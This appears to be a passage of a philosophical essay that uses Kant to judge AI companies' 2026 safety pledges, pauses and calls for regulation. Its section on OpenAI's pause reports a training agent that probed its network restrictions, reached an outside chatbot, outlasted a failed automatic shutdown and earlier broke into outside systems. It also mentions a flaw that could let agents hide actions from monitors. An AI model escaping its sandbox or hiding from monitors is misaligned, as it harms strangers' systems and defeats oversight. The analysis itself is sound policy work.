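Companies can benefit commercially from calling for regulation. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the two companies were speaking out ahead of the midterm elections and their own stock market listings, and that experts thought they wanted public favour and a hand in setting their own safety rules. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training. Both replies have some force, because a company can mean what it says even when it benefits from saying it, and pausing training is a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay.

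A company risks especially little by supporting a law that can't pass. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes it needs in the new Senate, but that overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. While Trump opposes binding rules, a company can therefore demand strict ones without much risk of having to obey them. Wiblin also lists measures that might win large majorities in both parties, such as protecting whistleblowers, making companies report incidents to Congress, and requiring them to secure model weights before training more powerful models. Support for these measures is a better test of a company's sincerity, because they could bind it next year. Whistleblower protection, for example, would make it easier for A's own staff to reveal things that embarrass it.

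A company may also support only weak rules. A signatory can point to the accord as proof of responsibility and say that legislation may come later. Companies can use transparency laws in the same way, although these laws can also lead to stricter ones. In June, Anthropic moved from asking for disclosure to asking for compulsory testing, citing what its model Claude Mythos Preview had revealed about risks to computer security.

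Some critics say that Amodei's outline is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, whereas Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Kant's postulate requires people to accept a common authority, but it doesn't settle whether that authority should choose a ban, a waiting period or something else. Amodei fulfils his part of the duty if he argues against the ban openly and his company obeys it once it becomes law.

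### Sacks's objection

The most damaging failure is **regulatory capture**, in which an industry's leading companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Malone News, a partisan newsletter, cites the American meatpackers as a precedent. The large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell meat in Europe. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the large packers got the Treasury to keep paying the inspectors, and their smaller competitors had to meet the new federal requirements too. Inspected meat may still have been safer, and capture is harder to see when the law also does some good.

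David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, thinks Amodei's plan is an obvious case. He wrote that the risk assessments, audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell one family of models, and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. VandeHei and Allen answer that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter until few safeguards remain.

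That answer doesn't address cost. A better answer is that a law can exempt most small developers. Under Anthropic's June proposal, as The Decoder describes it, the duties would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A firm that adapts an existing model to sort its invoices would fall far below these thresholds. The strictest duties in the FRONTIER Act would begin at a still higher level. So Sacks's objection is strong against a law without such thresholds, and Amodei's outline leaves the details open.

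Thresholds based on size could miss a small company that builds something dangerous. Kant tests a public law by asking whether a whole people could agree to it. He says a war tax fails this test if it burdens some landowners and exempts others of the same class. By analogy, the law may treat A more strictly than a small firm if A's models are more dangerous, but it should hold both to the same safety standard if their models are equally dangerous. The public could pay for the safety tests so that their cost doesn't keep small firms from competing. Anthropic's proposal moves toward regulating by danger, since it would eventually replace thresholds based on computing power with thresholds based on what models can do.

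Sacks had made a different objection in September, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission, and that demanding their preferred regulations in exchange for slowing down will look like blackmail. He added that they already have reason to be careful, since a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could cost them a fortune in lawsuits.

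Much of this is right. A owes the public its safety work whether or not Congress acts, and it would be wrong to say that the dangerous runs will continue until its bill passes. But a voluntary slowdown doesn't bind whichever company reaches the frontier next, and lawsuits can't repair the worst harms. Sacks also tells the two companies not to form a cartel, then says the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is for them to agree not to build it. Five days after his post, the four subscribers sued over what they claim was roughly such an agreement. A law would let the companies hold back together without a private pact.

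His remaining charge is that the evaluator METR is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff. Hot Air goes further and claims that Anthropic and its associates control the whole network of institutions that such regulation would rely on. Neither charge requires proof that METR's staff are dishonest, just as Josef could reasonably refuse Marta's brother as a judge even if the brother were scrupulous. The best reply is to change who chooses the evaluators. An agency could license them, assign them to companies and pay them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act includes rules on conflicts of interest and an annual review of the assessors' independence. Anthropic would lose little by supporting such rules if its evaluators are as independent as it believes.

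## The four checks applied to pauses and pledges made in 2026

Suppose A accepts evaluators that an agency chooses and supports a bill that would reduce its lead. It passes the fourth check, but Congress may need years to act, and A has a training run planned for next month. Do A's efforts to establish the law change how much it must hold back until Congress acts? The three possible answers, and the verdicts on real companies, are inferences from Kant's and Ripstein's arguments.

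### Does building law replace restraint?

One answer is that A has no duty to hold back while B is free to go ahead, and owes only an honest effort to bring about rules for both. This stays close to §42, where the serious wrong is being willing to stay in a lawless condition, since A is not willing to stay in one. A may also be more useful in bringing about such rules if it keeps up, because legislators listen more to a company whose models matter.

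Suppose that one of A's agents keeps getting into a dental clinic's patient files. A could prevent this by taking the agent offline for a week. Instead, it sends Congress a draft bill on agent security and keeps the agent running. The dentist isn't competing with any developer, and a law passed next year won't protect her files in the meantime.

A second answer is that A must hold back as much as it would if B were doing the same, and must also work for common legal rules. The main argument is that the danger to the public doesn't shrink while Congress debates. A company that keeps racing while it asks for limits also gives people a reason to doubt that it wants them.

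Anthropic's history shows a problem with this answer. In the summer of 2022 the company had finished training its first Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than any Amodei had seen. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, he held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. The delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that "it's not totally clear-cut".

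Suppose Anthropic had completed the safety tests by the time ChatGPT came out, leaving only the worry about a race. Under the second answer, Anthropic would have had to keep Claude off the market for as long as OpenAI kept selling. It is hard to say to whom Anthropic would have owed this. OpenAI had no right to a market without competitors, and withholding a second, well-tested chatbot would have protected hardly anyone.

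The third answer avoids both problems. A must do whatever it owes the public, regardless of what its rivals do. It may let any further restraint depend on what they do, provided that it works toward binding rules. Under this answer, the dentist is protected at once, and Anthropic could have released Claude as soon as its tests were finished.

The main problem with this answer is that A decides how much it owes the public. Suppose A's safety team asks for six months of testing, and the directors reply that A owes the public only six weeks and that the rest is optional and must wait for B. They may be right, but they have a lot to gain from that conclusion. It would help to ask how long A would test if B closed down tomorrow. If the answer is six months, competition has probably led A to cut testing that it regards as necessary. This is evidence, not proof, since people often do more than they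 owe when it is easy. A should at least be able to defend its six weeks to an outsider without mentioning B.

The word "provided" doesn't give B a right to have A wait if A does nothing to establish common rules. A has two separate duties, and neglecting the duty to work for common rules doesn't enlarge the other. But A can then no longer honestly cite the lack of rules as its reason for racing. Read this way, the third answer is the most plausible of the three, because it separates what A owes strangers from what it might owe competitors.

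The first check gives the same result for all three decisions discussed next. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, under the same legislature and courts, so they aren't in a state of nature with each other. With Chinese developers, the parties in a state of nature are the US and Chinese governments.

### Anthropic drops a pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company pledged to test its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not to release a model it found too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. TIME reported in 2024 that Amodei hoped the policy would pressure competitors to make similar commitments and eventually inspire binding regulation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies.

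In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei had prepared readers for the change a month earlier in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Mowshowitz complained in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei had said flatly that others would go ahead regardless, and had ruled out trying to do much about it.

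Anthropic already owed the people its models might endanger most of what it promised in the old pledge. It can withdraw its promise to them, but its duty would stay the same, whatever the size of its lead.

A condition about competitors would suit a pause meant only to slow a race. The old policy may have included some restraint of that kind, since a company that plans its safeguards years ahead can easily ask more of itself than reasonable care requires. In the new version, Anthropic distinguishes the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. The distinction is sound, but Anthropic should be ready to pause alone until the safeguards are adequate.

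In Anthropic's favour, if the most careful company stops, less careful ones will set the pace, and the public may end up in more danger. This argument from total risk is weaker as a standing policy than as a plea in an emergency, because in an emergency Anthropic would have to produce figures, whereas under the policy it only has to find that it lacks a significant lead. It may usually lack one. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei as saying that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

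On the third check, Anthropic had no duty to its rivals to keep the pledge, because they had given it no assurance that they would pause. The pledge had also given them little assurance, because Anthropic could rewrite it. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an earlier example in May 2025. Anthropic sorts its protections into numbered levels, and in 2023 it had promised to define the fourth level by the time it reached the third. When it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, it had not published the detailed warning signs that this promise covered. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic added that its current policy included capability thresholds for the fourth level.

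Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can walk it back without public scrutiny. Anthropic can fairly answer the concern about scrutiny by pointing out that it keeps the old versions on its website, along with a document that marks the changes. Those records don't help a competitor that had matched the promise, since the competitor could read about the change but couldn't hold Anthropic to the original.

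A company that finds a rule too burdensome to keep alone has good reason to ask for a law that makes others keep it too. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, which legislators can use, and in June it asked for compulsory testing. But Congress has still not passed such a law. Anthropic gave up the pledge well before there was anything to replace it, and on the fourth check it would have done better to keep the pledge until there was.

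OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work voluntarily before the end of 2026, so the newsletter Transformer was too pessimistic when it titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was trying to find obscure information without using the internet. When its searches failed, it began to probe the network restrictions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the agent reached an outside chatbot, tested it with a simple question about France, and then sent 18 more requests for help with its task. OpenAI's automatic shutdown didn't work, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert.

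OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. It said its safety case, the argument that the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. The pause would last until OpenAI had confirmed the repair and tested the system further for weaknesses. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, notes that this was the second halt in three months and that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again.

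OpenAI owed nearly all of this to the public. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it knew what a model with an unexpected connection might do to strangers' computers. Once the assumption behind the safety case had failed, every other run that relied on the same network controls was also suspect, and OpenAI was right to stop those too. Only continuing the pause after the repairs and tests were complete could have depended on what rivals did, and OpenAI didn't attempt that. It resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

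This affects how we should take OpenAI's complaint on 30 November that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI may well have lost ground to its rivals, but it has no more claim to credit for a sacrifice than a restaurant that closes its kitchen to deal with rats. If another company ran similar agents behind similar restrictions and never checked them, it neglected the public and gained time on OpenAI by doing so. OpenAI then has a good complaint against that company, and against a legislature that lets this happen.

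Sydney von Arx, who founded the AI safety organisation Nightingale, wanted more than a pause. In Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026), she asked whether OpenAI would patch the problem and restart as fast as possible, or find the root cause. OpenAI's October account partly answers her question. The company had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, and used them to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these and found no route that an agent could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

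That is a wider search than a company looking for a quick fix would make. Still, eleven days is a short time to find the root of a problem that had survived the repairs made after July, and outsiders have to take much of the account on trust. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified this.

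Two weeks before the incident, Pachocki had written that he expected laboratories to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026). His expectation gave OpenAI no assurance from its rivals when it paused. By its own account, OpenAI didn't know what standards they followed, and it was right not to wait until it did.

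The pause did less for the fourth check. OpenAI published what had gone wrong, warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had misused, and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Legislators need this kind of evidence. But OpenAI said that it would resume only "when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left the decision to OpenAI alone, whereas an enforceable rule would also require someone outside the company to be confident. OpenAI had called for national regulation earlier that month, but President Trump made a federal rule look unlikely when he said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

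### Anthropic waits until January

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said there had been no incident and the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". The company wanted more time to protect its models against theft and to make their behaviour more reliable. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

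According to UA.News, dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei accepts that they will make up for part of the delay.

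Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* lists other restrictions he announced. Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models because they had not met the standards it thought necessary, and it limited the use of one model inside the company while testing continued. It will also try a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build more powerful ones.

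The second check is harder to apply here than to OpenAI's pause, because nothing had visibly gone wrong. Anthropic owed the public the postponement of its releases if the models fell short of a necessary standard. The same goes for the internal limits, because an agent inside the company can get out, as OpenAI's did. Whether Anthropic also owed the six weeks depends largely on what "a higher standard" means. UA.News reports that Anthropic had decided the next generation required better alignment and security than it then had. If that judgment is right, going ahead in November would have exposed people to a danger that Anthropic knew about, so it had to wait. If the existing safeguards already met any reasonable standard, the six weeks were optional, and Anthropic could have made them conditional on what OpenAI did.

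Outsiders can't yet tell which it was. The promise to extend the delay does suggest that Anthropic considers it necessary, because the extension depends on safety progress, not on what competitors do. The embedded evaluators could help by stating publicly in January which safeguards had improved and whether the November ones would have been good enough.

The 14-day wait raises a similar problem, since it is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. On the third answer, this could be consistent. Two weeks might be enough for the examination that Anthropic owes the public, while the remaining weeks would slow the whole industry and make sense only if everyone observed them. But if researchers need 60 days to find out whether a model is safe to use in this way, Anthropic should already be waiting that long. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period,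 and the trial's results would help whoever writes the rule.

Amodei calls the delay substantial, given how close the companies are. Six weeks is about half the lead over a rival three months behind. But a few weeks earlier, METR had found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, which makes the delay look smaller. If that speed applied to all its work, Anthropic could lose six weeks of a year and still make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old rate. The comparison is crude, since only pretraining has stopped, but it explains why some critics were unimpressed. Mowshowitz thinks that even the standard Anthropic wants others to copy is "still woefully inadequate". Jacob Coxon, who had left his research job at Anthropic, accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

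Amodei replies that a full stop would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would forgo great benefits. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Unlike the February policy, this statement has no condition about rivals. But it would not require Anthropic to stop if the company believed that safe AI was possible in general but lacked adequate safeguards for the model it was about to train, which is the situation the old pledge covered.

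Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, eleven days after they began trading. Other news may have contributed, and one day's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost the company. Whether the delay was good publicity doesn't matter for the second check, because people who needed the safety work are no worse protected if Anthropic also profited from it.

Anthropic had no assurance from OpenAI or anyone else that they would wait too, and it didn't ask for any. It also gave them little assurance, since it may not repeat the experiment. This decision is the best of the three on the fourth check, because Amodei announced it together with an outline of a law that would make such measures compulsory for everyone, including Anthropic. If a few months is not a "significant lead", the February policy did not require Anthropic to wait, so in November the company held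 back more than it had committed to.

### Changing one fact about A and B

Real decisions differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to see what each check contributes. So take A and B again, in the same country, each about to start a training run. A's engineers need six weeks to finish the safety work the new model requires. A could then wait another seven weeks, three months in all, just to reduce the pressure on B to hurry. No law covers the matter, and B has promised nothing. A supports a bill that would make both of them wait three months. A must take the six weeks to finish the safety work, but it doesn't have to wait the other seven. It should keep supporting the bill, or another fair one with a better chance of passing.

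**B gives verified assurance.** B announces that it will wait three months, and inspectors whom A trusts confirm that it hasn't started. A still owes the public exactly six weeks of waiting. Waiting the other seven weeks is now much more likely to be worthwhile, though A still doesn't owe that to B. But if A has been telling everybody since the summer that it would wait if B did, B has now done its part. Starting after six weeks anyway would show that B's conduct was never A's real reason for not waiting, and B would be foolish to trust A's next offer.

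If the assurance came from a law that let an agency stop B, that law would almost certainly bind A too, and A would owe the seven weeks because the law required them.

**A law is pending.** This time B has promised nothing, but the bill has passed one chamber of Congress. It would apply to every training run that starts after 1 July. A may still plan by the rules in force, because a bill isn't a law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Nobody could expect a company to halt its work until such a slow process had finished. In The Indian Express, he concludes that companies should set voluntary standards while they wait. A can do so within the limits of competition law, but it can't put off its six weeks of safety work on the ground that Congress will soon decide how long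 such work should take.

The case changes if A had planned its run for August and moves it to 28 June to escape the new rule. A breaks no law, and it has taken its six weeks. But it is now doing more than declining to do something extra, because it is helping to ensure that the law starts with its most important case already outside it. Marta would be doing the same if she fenced in the valley's only spring a week before the new court opened. Someone who sincerely wanted the law wouldn't do this. If A had always planned to start on 28 June, it could go ahead.

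**A lobbies against the law.** Suppose A says in public that it would gladly wait if everyone had to, while its lobbyists ask senators to remove the waiting period and suggest nothing in its place. A still owes the public six weeks. It doesn't owe anyone the other seven weeks, because A's bad behaviour doesn't give B a right to them. But A can no longer cite the lack of common rules as its reason for racing, because it is helping to prevent those rules.

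In the valley, such conduct might have had worse consequences for A. On the reading that protects people who are ready to accept a common judge, Josef would have to keep off Marta's field if she asked for a court and he blocked it. B gains no similar power over A because they already have a court, and Congress has to pass the bill despite A's objections. A could still pass the fourth check while opposing the bill if its lobbyists published an amendment requiring A to wait.
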